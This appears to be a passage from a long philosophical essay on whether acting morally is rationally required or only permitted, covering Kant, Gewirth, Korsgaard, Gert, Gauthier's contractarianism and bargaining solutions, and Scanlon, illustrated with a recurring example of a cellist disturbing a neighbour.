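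Nelson (2018) uses another of Kant's formulas, which forbids treating humanity merely as a means, to argue that wrongdoers are irrational. On this view, to treat a person as a mere means is to judge one's own end more valuable than that person's humanity. But everyone who reasons autonomously about what to do is already committed to regarding humanity as a "grounding value", so the wrongdoer's judgements are inconsistent. The argument avoids the problem about maxims, but it depends heavily on this commitment. The borrower may well have to value his own capacity to choose ends, since he relies on it whenever he thinks an end worth pursuing, but he can still ask why this commits him to valuing the lender's capacity equally.

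### Gewirth's argument from action to rights

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to answer that question in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He asked what a person must accept simply because he acts, and put the answer in the first person:

1. I act for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least good enough to act for.
3. I cannot act for any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so I must regard these as necessary goods.
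4. So I must have freedom and well-being.
5. So I have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes.
7. So every agent with purposes has the same right.
8. So I ought to respect other people's freedom and well-being as well as my own.

Gewirth defined freedom as control over one's own behaviour, and well-being as life, health and whatever else successful action requires. He claimed that an agent who denies any step of his argument contradicts himself. A thief, for example, denies his victim something that he must claim for himself on the same ground. Gewirth did not try to prove that rights exist independently of anyone's point of view.

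Most of the criticism concerns the fifth step. A boxer who wants to win needs his opponent not to knock him out, but he does not think the opponent ought to hold back. Jan Narveson, a critic of Gewirth, made the general point that acting for a purpose requires enough non-interference from other people, which is different from a right to it. An agent can also avoid interference by locking the door or being lucky.

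Gewirth replied that an agent who denies he has the right accepts that other people may interfere with his freedom and well-being, and so that he may be left without them. But according to the fourth step, he must have them. A defender can add that the boxing example is misleading, because a boxer can give up boxing, but nobody can keep acting without what all action requires. Defenders also stress that the right in the fifth step is only prudential. The agent claims it because of what he needs, without yet relying on any belief in fairness. Deryck Beyleveld defended the argument along Gewirth's lines in his book *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991).

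The reply confuses two senses of "must" and "may". When the agent says that he *must* have freedom, he means that he cannot act without it, and when he grants that others *may* take it, he means only that no rule forbids them. He can believe both without contradiction and still do everything in his power to stop them.

Calling the right "prudential" also creates a problem two steps later. If the thief claims only that others should leave him alone from his own standpoint, then generalising the claim shows him only that thieves should keep out from the householder's standpoint, which he already knew. He reaches the eighth step only if the householder's need is a reason for *him*. The fifth step could supply this by saying that other people have reason to respect his needs as such, but then that step already assumes the moral conclusion.

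### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Korsgaard looked for the missing connection in what it is to be an agent. Wallace and Kiesewetter classify her as a Kantian constructivist. On this view, the principles of practical reason bind people because nobody can be a rational agent without being committed to them. The principles neither describe independent facts nor express feelings.

Suppose that at half past nine the cellist wants to play on, wants to sleep, and dislikes the thought of meeting the driver on the stairs. If the strongest impulse simply moved her arm, the movement would be something that happened in her. For it to be her own action, Korsgaard argues, she has to decide as a whole person which impulse to follow, and this takes a principle. The principle must also be general, because if she made up a new one for each impulse, nothing would distinguish her from whichever impulse won.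 Korsgaard identifies this requirement with Kant's requirement to act only on principles one can will as universal laws. Violating it makes an action bad as an action, much as a leaking roof makes a house bad as a house. No one can avoid acting, because human beings are, in Korsgaard's words, "condemned to choice and action".

But a general principle need not be a moral one. "Always put my career first" is general, and a cellist who lived by it could have an orderly character. Korsgaard also argues that reasons are public by nature, so anyone who reasons at all must give some weight to other people's reasons. Critics have found this the hardest part of her argument to accept, and Kant's borrower and Gewirth's thief could reject the same step.

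Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, raised an objection that would apply even if Korsgaard were right about what agents are. He imagines a sceptic who is content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that Korsgaard thinks every agent has, and who asks why he should be an agent instead. Enoch compares agency to a game like chess, whose rules make it the game it is but bind only people who have some reason to play. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, gives the example of a player whose building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct chess move, but he ought to leave. If agency is similar, its standards give a person reasons only when he already has a reason to be an agent, and he cannot get that reason from the standards.

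Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, answers that agency is unlike any game. A person who gives up chess acts as an agent in doing so, and in whatever else he does intentionally. He can also consider whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but considering whether to be an agent means weighing reasons, which is what agents do. The sceptic who asks Enoch's question is therefore already an agent. A creature with no concern for reasons might utter the same words, but it would not be posing a challenge. Enoch anticipated some of this and suggested that the sceptic might take part in agency under protest, without adopting its aims. Ferrero replies that taking part in this way is itself something people do intentionally.

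Silverstein thinks "inescapable" is the wrong word, because people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. They may have to do something first, such as lie down, but a man also has to do something in his office to leave it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable. Silverstein keeps another part of the answer, that questions about what one has reason to do make sense only from an agent's standpoint. This is a better defence, because it doesn't assume that whatever people cannot avoid must have authority over them.

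Even if the defence succeeds, it protects only the standards that belong to agency, and Ferrero says he is not trying to show that moral standards are among them. A burglar who watches a house for a month, picks his night and keeps to his plan is exercising agency with some skill. He has no wish to be a shmagent, and Korsgaard still has to show what he is doing badly *as an agent*.

### Wrongdoers who seem to make no mistake

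Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian moral philosopher at Cambridge, wanted ethics to be thoroughly rational. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) he concluded, to his dismay, that reason supports two ultimate principles. One is impartial benevolence, the principle that one person's good matters no more than another's from "the point of view of the universe". The other is rational egoism, the principle that it is reasonable for each person to aim at his own greatest good. Sidgwick could not dismiss egoism, because the distinction between one person and another seemed to him real and fundamental. The cellist will live her own life and not the driver's, and it would be strange if this made no difference to what she has reason to care about.

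He also saw that an egoist can avoid refutation by claiming only that it is reasonable for him to pursue his own happiness. If the egoist instead claims that his happiness is good absolutely, one can ask why other people's happiness is not.

The two principles usually recommend much the same conduct, since honest people tend to keep their friends and stay out of prison. Sidgwick thought that only a God or a moral order that rewards duty could guarantee that the principles always agree, and he could not prove that either exists. Where they conflict, he wrote, practical reason is divided against itself, and people have to decide by non-rational impulse.

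This counts against the requirement claim, but if both principles are strict requirements, it counts equally against the permission claim. The cellist would then act against reason by one principle or the other, whether she gave up her chance of the job or kept it. She avoids this only if each principle makes an option reasonable without making the alternative unreasonable.

Kant held that moral requirements are special because they apply to people whatever they want. In *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972), Philippa Foot pointed out that the rules of etiquette do too. Someone who receives an invitation written in the third person should answer it in the third person, even if he finds this silly. But nobody thinks he is irrational if he ignores the rule. So a rule can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to follow it. On Foot's view, a man who cares nothing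 for morality may be a villain, but he is irrational only if he defeats his own purposes. The orthogonality thesis in artificial intelligence similarly separates good reasoning from good aims by holding that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal.

Foot did not think this weakened morality. People who care about justice and about other people's suffering have reason enough to act well, and she compared them to volunteers who fight for a city without being conscripted. Her comparison with etiquette shows that a rule can apply to people whatever they want without giving them a reason to follow it, but moral rules might still give people reasons in some way that etiquette doesn't. Her account of irrationality also assumes that reasons depend on what a person wants or cares about, which she later stopped believing.

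Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, reaches a similar conclusion without the assumption. He is willing to suppose that people have reasons that do not depend on their desires, and even that etiquette supplies some. Morality, he argues, is then one source of reasons among several. In one case, Andrea must choose between a distant college that she longs to attend and a local one. If she stays, she can live at home and comfort her parents, who have lost a younger child, with very little sacrifice on her part. Dorsey thinks that morality probably requires her to stay, but that she would be justified in going because it matters so much to her. In another case, Sarah has promised a friend to greet the Queen with "Hey there, Queensie!" as a political statement. He thinks she morally ought to keep the promise, but would hardly be irrational to follow protocol instead.

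Samuel Scheffler has suggested instead that morality itself may allow people to pursue their own projects, in which case Andrea does nothing wrong by leaving. Dorsey replies that we are confident that she is justified before we have settled whether she acts wrongly. But we may be confident only because we can already see that leaving would not be *very* wrong. Dorsey sets aside truly awful cases, such as a dancer who would have to murder someone to give the performance of his life, and his own verdict changes in those cases. His examples are good evidence that a person can have sufficient reason to do something mildly wrong, but they provide little evidence about serious wrongs.

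### Gert's account of irrational action

Bernard Gert began with irrationality, and defined a rational action as any action that is not irrational. According to the course notes *Bernard Gert, Common Morality Part II, The Moral Theory*, he wanted a sense of "rational" in which it would be absurd to ask "Why do what is rationally required?" He therefore defined an irrational action as one that harms the agent, or increases the agent's risk of harm, when the agent has no adequate reason for it. The basic harms are death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure.

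For Gert, a reason is a fact about how an action would reduce harm or bring a benefit to anyone. An action needs a reason only if it would harm the person doing it, but the reason can be good done to anyone. It is irrational to stay in the path of a speeding truck to win a dollar, but not to jump in front of it to save a child. Harming someone is never a reason, so a man who ruins himself just to ruin a rival is irrational. People need no reason to turn down a benefit, so someone who skips a funny film because he does not feel like going is not being irrational.

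Gert did not think there was a single correct exchange rate between harms. Some patients will accept severe pain for a few more months of life and others will not, and he did not want to call either group irrational. He counted a reason as adequate if a significant number of otherwise rational people believe it is. The course notes set out his argument that acting morally is always rationally permitted:

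1. Following a moral rule either harms the agent or does not.
2. If it does not harm him, it is not irrational.
3. If it does harm him, the harm is relevant to whether he would be justified in breaking the rule.
4. If the harm and the other morally relevant facts do justify breaking the rule, he may break it and avoid the harm.
5. If they do not, he has an adequate reason to accept the harm, so it is not irrational to follow the rule.

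Suppose the cellist will lose the orchestra job if she stops at half past nine. If that loss is serious enough, and the driver would lose only a few minutes' sleep, she may be justified in continuing to play, and then morality does not require her to stop. If she is not justified, that is because of what her playing does to him, and plenty of sensible people would think sparing him a good enough reason to stop.

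The fifth step is much weaker when breaking the rule would hurt nobody on the particular occasion. According to a review of Gert's book *Common Morality*, Gert decides whether a violation is justified by comparing the consequences of everyone knowing that violations of that kind are allowed with the consequences of everyone knowing that they are not. By this test, a man might have to pay a ruinous tax bill even if his payment would help nobody noticeably, because a general permission to evade such bills would be disastrous. But Gert also says that only harms avoided and benefits gained provide reasons. Gert would therefore have to find some benefit in that one payment or admit that such a bill justifies evasion.

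The same reviewer objects more generally that people also act irrationally when they do what they think they ought not to do, whether or not it harms them. A boy brought up to believe that he must report a runaway slave might hide the man instead. He would be acting well but against his own judgement, so the reviewer would call him irrational, and moral action would not always be rational. This is a fair correction to Gert's definition, but it does little to weaken the permission claim, because nothing morality requires of the boy is contrary to reason. His irrationality lies in the conflict between his belief and his action, which he would resolve by giving up the belief.

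Chang, in *Two Conceptions of Reasons for Action*, questions Gert's idea that a reason is something that can turn an irrational action into a rational one. She calls such reasons "toggles" and argues that reasons are more like weights. For example, the main reason to have a root canal may be that it will prevent much worse pain. If the laughing gas would also help you understand Hegel, as William James reported it had helped him, that counts slightly in favour of the operation, though it could never justify it alone. Chang seems right. She also notes that one can treat reasons as weights and still deny that rationality requires people to do whatever has the most weight behind it, so Gert's conclusion does not depend on reasons being toggles.

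### Why the weaker claim is easier to defend

Kant, Gewirth and Korsgaard all had to show that it is irrational to ignore other people's interests, even for someone who does not care about them. For the permission claim, that acting rightly is not irrational, it is enough that other people's interests can justify a sacrifice when someone chooses to make it. Most people already believe this, including many who would never make the sacrifice, since they do not think a firefighter is irrational to risk her life for a stranger.

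In *Brute Rationality*, Gert's son Joshua explains how a reason could be strong enough to justify risking one's life but too weak to require anything. He argues that reasons have two logically distinct roles, requiring actions and justifying them (Gert 2004). According to a review of the book, he supports the distinction with an analogy from morality, where some considerations justify an act without requiring it. For example, a threat to your life may justify you in injuring an attacker, but you do nothing wrong if you run away instead. A reason can therefore strongly justify an action without coming any closer to requiring it. If so, the cellist can have an excellent reason to stop and still not be irrational to go on.

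A determined egoist will still say that the firefighter is irrational unless she gains from taking the risk. His position is consistent, and Gert has no proof against it. But the egoist has to condemn as foolish much conduct that almost everyone admires, and he has little to support him except the principle in dispute. Someone who holds Foot's earlier view can accept the permission claim for people who care about others, but may see no point in a sacrifice made by someone who doesn't. Gert disagrees because he does not count desires as basic reasons.

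Gert defends the view that reason permits moral action without requiring it in a review of his work, *Justified Morality* (2001). If reason ever prohibited acting morally, he writes, one would sometimes have to advocate either irrational or immoral behaviour. If reason always required it, all immoral actions would be irrational, even those that clearly serve the agent's interests. Kant would gladly have accepted the second consequence, so this argument hardly refutes him. It is more persuasive given what Gert means by "irrational". He connects irrational action with behaviour that is a symptom of mental disorder, and notes that many people treat irrationality as a ground for overruling a person's decisions. A careful embezzler ought to be stopped for the sake of his victims, not because he can no longer look after himself.

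Gert did argue that it is irrational for people not to endorse morality publicly if they rely only on beliefs that all rational people share. He reasoned that everyone is vulnerable to harm from other people, and that those who refuse to endorse rules against harm will look dangerous and increase their own risk. But an embezzler can publicly endorse honesty without practising it. Nielsen's objection to Baier therefore applies here too, and David Gauthier later tried to meet it by arguing that keeping fair agreements is rational even for the self-interested.

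On Gert's account, someone who would rather act wrongly and expects to get away with it is therefore not irrational. Gert accepted this even for vandals who are sure that nobody will catch them and do the damage for no reason. He agrees that the harm to others is a reason for a vandal to stop, but thinks the vandal may disregard it without being irrational. The reviewer of *Common Morality* thinks that whether people have good reasons to act morally, and how strong those reasons are, matters more than whether acting wrongly is irrational. That is probably the better question, but Gert's definition of irrationality cannot settle whether the victims' interests give the vandal *more* reason to stop than his own enjoyment gives him to continue.

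Gert also thought that selfishness causes less of the world's harm than this debate might suggest. In his view, people do far more harm out of racism, nationalism or religion, often against their own interests. They usually believe that their actions benefit somebody, but evidence can show that they are wrong.

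## Settling conflicts of interest by agreement

Someone who cares nothing for his victims may still want things he can get only with other people's cooperation. Philosophers in the *contractarian* tradition, which goes back to Thomas Hobbes in the seventeenth century, start from this fact. They hold that a settlement is fair if rational parties would agree to it when each looked after his own interests, meaning whatever he happens to want. *Resource Rational Contractualism*, a recent theory of moral psychology, describes this as a recurrent idea about how people should act when their choices affect one another. If this approach works, it provides a method for settling conflicts and gives a selfish person a reason to accept the result.

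Contractarians usually measure what people want in *utilities*, numbers that represent how strongly someone prefers an outcome. They set these numbers using the person's preferences about gambles. Suppose the cellist's best outcome counts as 1 and her worst as 0. If she likes a quiet compromise exactly as much as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, the compromise has a utility of 2/3. These numbers do not show whether she wants the compromise more than the driver does.

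### The prisoner's dilemma

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, retells a story that game theorists had long used. Police hold two men, Jack and Zack, on a serious charge, and each must decide whether to confess, with no way of affecting the other's choice. If only one confesses, he gets a light sentence for helping the prosecution and the other gets the maximum. If both confess, both get heavy sentences, though short of the maximum. If neither does, the court can convict them only of a lesser crime, and their sentences are slightly heavier than the light one. Suppose each man cares only about his own sentence and the utilities are as follows, with Jack's first:

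| | Zack stays silent | Zack confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Jack stays silent** | 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1 |
| **Jack confesses** | 1, 0 | 1/3, 1/3 |

If Zack stays silent, Jack gets 1 by confessing and 2/3 by staying silent. If Zack confesses, Jack gets 1/3 by confessing and nothing by staying silent. Jack therefore does better to confess whatever Zack does, and Zack can reason the same way. They both confess and get 1/3 each, although they would have got 2/3 each by staying silent.

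Promising each other silence beforehand would not help, because each would do best by breaking the promise while the other kept it. Ordinary bargains often have this structure. The cellist might offer to stop playing at half past nine if the driver gives up drilling on Sunday mornings. Both would gain from this agreement, but she would gain most if he stopped drilling and she kept playing late.

Hobbes imagined a "Foole" who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement after the other side has kept it. He answered that nobody will make agreements with a known cheat. The table shows when this answer works. Suppose a cheat gets 1 instead of 2/3 today, but people refuse to cooperate with him from then on, so he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3 on every later occasion. He gains a third once and loses a third each time afterwards, so he does at least as well by being honest if he can expect at least one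 more occasion on average, and neighbours who share a wall can expect hundreds.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) points out that Hobbes's answer works only if people can tell cheats from honest partners, which becomes harder as the community grows, and are willing to act on what they know. The answer also gives people no reason to be honest when they are sure that nobody will find out, and critics had already raised the same objection against Baier.

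### When a disposition to cooperate pays

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier tried to show that keeping a fair agreement can be rational even then. He compared two kinds of people. A *straightforward maximizer* always chooses what will serve her best at the moment of choice. A *constrained maximizer* does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement, even when she could profit by cheating, but only if she expects the others to do theirs. If everyone could see everyone else's disposition, two constrained maximizers would get 2/3 each, and any pair that included a straightforward maximizer would get 1/3 each, so constrained maximizers would never do worse than straightforward ones and would often do better.

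In real life people misjudge each other. Suppose that half the population are constrained maximizers, or "cooperators", and the other half are "exploiters". When two cooperators meet, they recognise each other with probability *p* and cooperate; otherwise both play safe. When a cooperator meets an exploiter, she mistakes him for a cooperator with probability *q*, and he takes advantage of her. Otherwise neither cooperates. The comparison then runs as follows:

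1. Anyone who neither cooperates nor falls victim to an exploiter gets 1/3.
2. A cooperator meets another cooperator half the time, and with probability *p* gets 2/3 instead of 1/3. This adds *p*/6 to what she can expect.
3. She meets an exploiter the other half of the time, and with probability *q* gets 0 instead of 1/3. This subtracts *q*/6.
4. An exploiter meets a cooperator half the time, and with probability *q* gets 1 instead of 1/3. This adds *q*/3 to what he can expect.
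5. So cooperators do better than exploiters only if *p*/6 − *q*/6 is greater than *q*/3, which means that *p* must be greater than 3*q*.

Cooperators therefore have to recognise each other more than three times as often as exploiters fool them. If they recognise each other in 80 per cent of their meetings and exploiters fool them in 20 per cent, a cooperator can expect a payoff of 0.43 and an exploiter 0.40. If exploiters fool them in 30 per cent, the exploiter does better, with 0.43 against 0.42. The threshold also depends on how common cooperators are, so honesty of Gauthier's kind is a better policy where more people are honest. The threshold falls towards two to one as nearly everybody becomes a cooperator, but it rises to eleven to one if only one person in ten is.

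An exploiter has good reason to learn to look trustworthy, which raises *q*. But even someone who accepts Gauthier's numbers can object that they show only that it is beneficial to *have* the disposition. A shopkeeper may benefit from a ferocious temper, since few people will rob a man who would chase them into traffic. But when a boy runs off with a tin of sardines, chasing him into traffic is still stupid. Similarly, the cellist may benefit from being someone who keeps agreements, but once the driver has given away his drill, it is unclear what reason she has to refrain from playing until eleven at night.

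Gauthier replied that rationality aims at doing as well as possible, but that this aim does not dictate how a person should deliberate at each moment. On his view, if one way of deliberating gets people better opportunities than another, it is more rational, and someone who has adopted it has no reason to drop it halfway through a bargain. This is persuasive about the cellist, who got the driver's cooperation only because the driver could tell she would keep her word. It is much less persuasive about the shopkeeper, and Gauthier's principle seems to treat the two alike. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, his critics remain unconvinced.

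In *Morals by Convention*, Chiotis (2012) objects that Gauthier never explains how people come to internalise the disposition. He proposes that social conventions, which grow out of repeated dealings, support it and spread information about who can be trusted. This is a more believable account of how people become reliable, but it again makes honesty depend on other people finding out who has been dishonest.

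### Braithwaite's two musicians

Even two people who are certain to keep an agreement have to settle its terms. Braithwaite (1955) took up this problem in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, partly to answer the complaint that moral philosophers never help anyone with a practical difficulty. His example closely resembles the cellist's. Luke, a classical pianist, and Matthew, a jazz trumpeter, live in adjoining flats, and each can hear the other play. Braithwaite asked how an arbitrator should divide the evenings between them.

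Each man most wants to play alone, which is assigned a value of 1. Luke's next choice is listening to Matthew (1/2), then silence (1/6), then both playing at once (0). Matthew gets less out of listening to Luke (2/9), and he prefers both playing (1/9) to silence (0). Having both or neither play is wasteful, so the arbitrator only has to decide how often each plays alone.

Suppes (1958), in his *Review of Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher*, explains how Braithwaite adapted a scheme by the mathematician Howard Raiffa. The arbitrator first works out what would happen if each man tried only to gain an advantage over the other. With these utilities, both would play. The arbitrator then keeps that relative advantage fixed and finds the arrangement that is best for both. To do this he must compare Luke's gains with Matthew's, which utilities derived from each man's own gambles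 do not allow. Braithwaite based a common unit on each player's cautious strategy, the one that guarantees him the most he can be sure of. He assumed that each man would gain equally by switching from this strategy to one that keeps the other's gains down, if the other stayed cautious. On this assumption one unit of Luke's utility is worth 5/6 of one of Matthew's, and Matthew should play on 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's. Both men then gain the same amount compared with an evening when both play.

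Suppes admired Braithwaite's attempt but doubted his choice of unit. Braithwaite had defended it almost entirely with geometrical arguments about symmetry, and Suppes did not think that two bachelors would accept an arbitrator's ruling because of the properties of a parabola. He had less sympathy for a philosopher who had mocked the whole attempt and asked who had ever heard of "such absurd computations". Suppes replied that a dispute between a union and a corporation would have sounded less absurd, and that nobody objects to textbook problems in mechanics because they are unrealistic. He was right, but a better-chosen example would not justify the unit.

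### Three ways to divide 100 dollars

Braithwaite built on the bargaining work of the mathematician John Nash, who had found a rule that needs no common unit. A simpler case than the musicians' shows how the rule works and how it differs from its rivals. A and B can split 100 dollars in any way they agree on, but they get nothing if they disagree. Let *s* be the fraction of the money that A gets. A's utility is *s*, so he values a coin toss for the whole hundred at 50 dollars. B is more cautious. His utility is the square root of 1 − *s*, so he values the same coin toss at only 25 dollars.

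Nash's rule chooses the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Here the product is *s*√(1 − *s*), which is largest when its square, *s*²(1 − *s*), is largest, at *s* = 2/3. To see why someone might find this reasonable, suppose A has 60 dollars and asks for one more. The extra dollar would raise his utility by about 1.7 per cent and lower B's by about 1.3 per cent. A can argue that he has proportionately more at stake until he reaches 66.7 dollars, where the two percentages are equal.

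Gauthier's rule in *Morals by Agreement* compares how much each party concedes. Each begins by claiming the most he could get without driving the other away, which here is the whole hundred. His *relative concession* is the proportion of that possible gain that he gives up. A concedes 1 − *s* and B concedes 1 − √(1 − *s*). Gauthier chose the division that makes the larger concession as small as possible. Giving A more money shrinks his concession and increases B's, so the larger one is smallest when they are equal. That happens when *s* = √(1 − *s*), or *s*² + *s* − 1 = 0, which gives *s* ≈ 0.618. Gauthier later restated the principle as making the smallest proportionate gain as large as possible, which gives the same answer here.

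A third rule maximizes the sum of utilities. It suits people who weigh everyone's interests together better than it suits bargainers. The sum *s* + √(1 − *s*) is largest at *s* = 3/4, where another dollar would add as much to B's utility as to A's.

| Rule | A's dollars | B's dollars | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest product (Nash) | 66.7 | 33.3 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| Smallest maximum concession (Gauthier) | 61.8 | 38.2 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
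| Largest sum | 75.0 | 25.0 | 0.750 | 0.500 |

All three rules are systematic, and following any of them involves no mistake in calculation. But their answers differ by more than 13 dollars in a hundred, so the fact that a method is systematic does not show that its answer is right.

Each rule also gives awkward results in similar cases. Doubling all of B's utilities doesn't change which gambles he would accept, but the rule that maximizes the sum of utilities then gives him the entire hundred dollars. That rule therefore needs a way to compare A's utilities with B's. The product and concession rules give the same divisions as before.

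Suppose instead that a donor promises to top B up to 25 dollars if A and B agree on a division that leaves B with less. A can now take the whole 100 dollars while B still has a utility of 1/2, which raises the product of their utilities from 0.385 to 0.5. Nash's rule therefore gives A everything, and B gets 25 dollars from the donor instead of the 33 he would otherwise have had. Gauthier's rule does not harm B in this way, but it has trouble with limits. If the law forbids A to take more than 70 dollars, Nash's rule still gives him 66.7. Under Gauthier's rule, A's opening claim drops to 70 and his share drops to 49.7, even though neither rule would have given him as much as 70 without the limit.

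The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry concludes from such comparisons that no solution to the bargaining problem is clearly best, because each satisfies some plausible conditions and violates others. Choosing between them requires a judgement about which conditions matter, and that judgement is partly moral. All three rules give B less than half the money because he is cautious about gambles, and he may be cautious because he is poor and needs his first 20 dollars for food. If A is rich, it is hard to see why B should get less because he is poor.

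Many people would give each of them 50 dollars. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how conventions evolve, simulated populations whose members meet in pairs and claim a third, a half or two thirds of a good, getting nothing if their claims add up to more than the whole. Strategies that earn more become more common. From most starting points, everyone ends up claiming half. Those who claim two thirds get anything only when they meet someone who claims a third, while those who claim half can also share with one another. This helps explain why an even split seems so natural. It does not justify the split, since the simulation would run the same way even if A needed the money more.

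### Bargaining power and people outside the bargain

Matthew gets more evenings than Luke partly because he minds it less when both men play at once. If talks break down and both play, Luke gets his worst outcome and Matthew does not, so Matthew can hold out for better terms. Nash's rule gives Matthew 13 evenings in every 14 if the alternative to agreement is that both play, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*. If the alternative is silence, which Matthew likes least, the rule gives him only 29 in 42. John Rawls, who wanted people to choose principles without knowing who they would turn out to be, complained that unconstrained bargaining distributes benefits "to each according to his threat advantage".

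Gauthier restricted what people may bring to the bargain. His *Lockean proviso* forbids anyone to better his own position by worsening someone else's. A slave-owner, for example, may not count his slaves among the assets he brings. The proviso also seems to rule out Matthew's threat to play at the same time as Luke, because Matthew would rather listen when Luke is playing and would join in only to put pressure on him. But the division depends on what would happen without an agreement, and ruling out the threat does not settle that. The proviso also leaves differences in talent and strength in place, and these too affect what people can hold out for.

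If the proviso is a moral rule, morality does not come wholly from agreement. Gauthier answered that it is a condition of rational agreement, because people will not willingly keep to terms they accepted under coercion. Chiotis reads him in the same way, and says the proviso is there to stop an unjust starting point from making the outcome of the bargaining unjust. The answer has some force when people can walk away, but those who cannot may keep to bad terms for generations because the alternative is worse, and the stronger side may find the terms easy to enforce. Condemning such an arrangement requires a reason that applies even if the arrangement lasts.

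The objection about those with nothing to offer is more serious. Jack and Zack's best agreement is to keep silent, which benefits both criminals but does not help their victims. A bargain for mutual advantage includes only people who can benefit or threaten the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* discusses several ways of including people with severe disabilities. Lawrence Becker argued that many disabled people can contribute if others accommodate them, and that an insurance scheme could cover the rest, since anyone might come to need it. This gives healthy people who fear an accident a reason to join, but it does not explain why they should pay for someone who already needs more care than he could ever return. Anita Silvers and Leslie Francis replied that cooperation depends on trust, and that dependent people help to create it by trusting their carers.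 This is often true, but surely an infant's claim not to be starved does not depend on how much the infant contributes to general trust.

Animals are in an even weaker position. Andrew Cohen suggested that they could acquire standing through people's agreements with each other. For example, Bob might cooperate with Jane only if she accepts duties towards his dog, and she would then owe those duties to the dog as well as to Bob. But a stray dog has no owner to bargain for it. Contractarians can explain well how people who need each other should share what they produce together, but they have no convincing account of what anyone owes to a creature that nobody needs or loves.

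### Whether an imaginary agreement gives a reason

The cellist and the driver have not actually bargained using Nash's formula. Hume pointed out that the promises of someone's ancestors do not bind him, and Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. A man who would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday, before learning that it was a masterpiece, has no duty to sell it at that price on Wednesday. Gauthier treated the imaginary bargain as a way of discovering what practical rationality requires of people who can gain by cooperating, not as a claim that they have consented to anything. This answers Dworkin's objection about consent, but the hypothetical agreement can then have authority only if rational people would all reach the same one. A and B might both be perfectly rational and still be unable to agree on whether A's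 fair share is 61.8 or 66.7 dollars.

The bargaining procedure also affects the result. If A can make one final offer and leave, and B cares only about money, B will accept a cent. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives a similar example. If A and B can exchange offers instead, B can expect more. Nash hoped to show that his rule predicts what rational people would agree to in realistic negotiations. Even if it does, the result depends on the kind of negotiation, and someone has to decide which kinds are fair.

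Nicholas Southwood objects that contractarians give the wrong reason for acting well. If the cellist breaks her word and the driver is exhausted as a result, her guilt ought to be about *him*. Southwood argues that Gauthier's theory gives her reason only to be annoyed with herself, as she might be after a bad investment. Gauthier's defenders can answer that the driver's interests help determine the terms of the bargain, and that people who live by fair terms come to value them for their own sake. Decent people may well develop this way, but then their motive is not the advantage that Gauthier used to justify the terms, and a person who never develops that motive has only the advantage to consider. Jean Hampton, who was sympathetic to the tradition, doubted that people who saw each other merely as useful could keep their agreements at all.

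Hampton nevertheless thought that self-interest belonged in the test. Suppose the cellist gives up every evening because her parents taught her to always put others first. She may not complain, and the driver may sincerely appreciate her kindness. But if we ask whether she would accept the arrangement without any affection for him or wish to please, we see that he gets everything and she gets nothing. Gauthier argued that fellow feeling can lead people to put up with institutions that exploit them. Bargaining theory can expose such exploitation even if selfishness is neither admirable nor common.

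### Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon kept the idea of agreement but changed the motive of the parties. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. His parties want to find principles they can justify to one another rather than get as much as possible. This view is usually called *contractualism*, to distinguish it from the contractarianism of Hobbes and Gauthier.

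To apply Scanlon's test, we compare the burdens a principle would place on each person affected with the burdens the alternatives would place on others. Luke can reasonably reject a principle that gives more evenings to whoever can better endure a fight, because Matthew's threat gives Luke no reason to think the result fair. Matthew could make a better case by arguing that an evening of listening is a heavier burden on him than on Luke, since he gets little from hearing the piano while Luke half enjoys the trumpet. The test allows this argument, which might even lead to a division close to Braithwaite's, but for a different reason.

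The test also differs from adding up utilities. In Scanlon's best-known example, Jones is trapped under equipment in a television transmitter room and suffers painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a World Cup match that a great many people are watching. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however large the audience, because the test compares individual objections, and no viewer's disappointment is nearly as bad as Jones's pain.

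Jones does not have to offer the viewers anything in return. A severely disabled person can reasonably reject a principle that abandons her, even if she contributes nothing to a common product. If someone cannot speak for herself, others can ask what a trustee could reject on her behalf. This is a large advantage over Gauthier's theory.

Critics reply that Scanlon's test already has morality built into the word "reasonably". If Luke may reject Matthew's terms because they are unfair, their unfairness explains what is wrong with them, and the test adds nothing. Scanlon can answer that Luke's objection need not mention fairness. Luke can point to the evenings he would lose and the weakness of Matthew's reasons for taking them. But people still have to judge, without a formula, which burdens are heavier and which reasons are good. Scanlon's test is systematic in that it specifies which considerations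 people must compare and doesn't let them give extra weight to their own, but it can't produce a figure like 61.8.

It also offers little to someone who has no wish to justify himself. An embezzler can understand that his victims could reject any principle that permitted what he does, and still take the money. Gauthier tried to show such a man that he was defeating his own purposes. Scanlon thought the man was missing something very important, but he reserved "irrational" for people who go against their own judgement of what they have reason to do.

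## Settling conflicts of interest by impartial weighing

People who apply Scanlon's test may not give extra weight to their own burdens, but the test has no scale for measuring burdens. Utilitarians propose one, which counts everyone's interests equally. They add up how far each option serves those interests and choose the option with the largest total. This would settle the quarrel between the cellist and the driver by calculation, if someone could show that impartial people must count and add this way.

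### Hare's debtor

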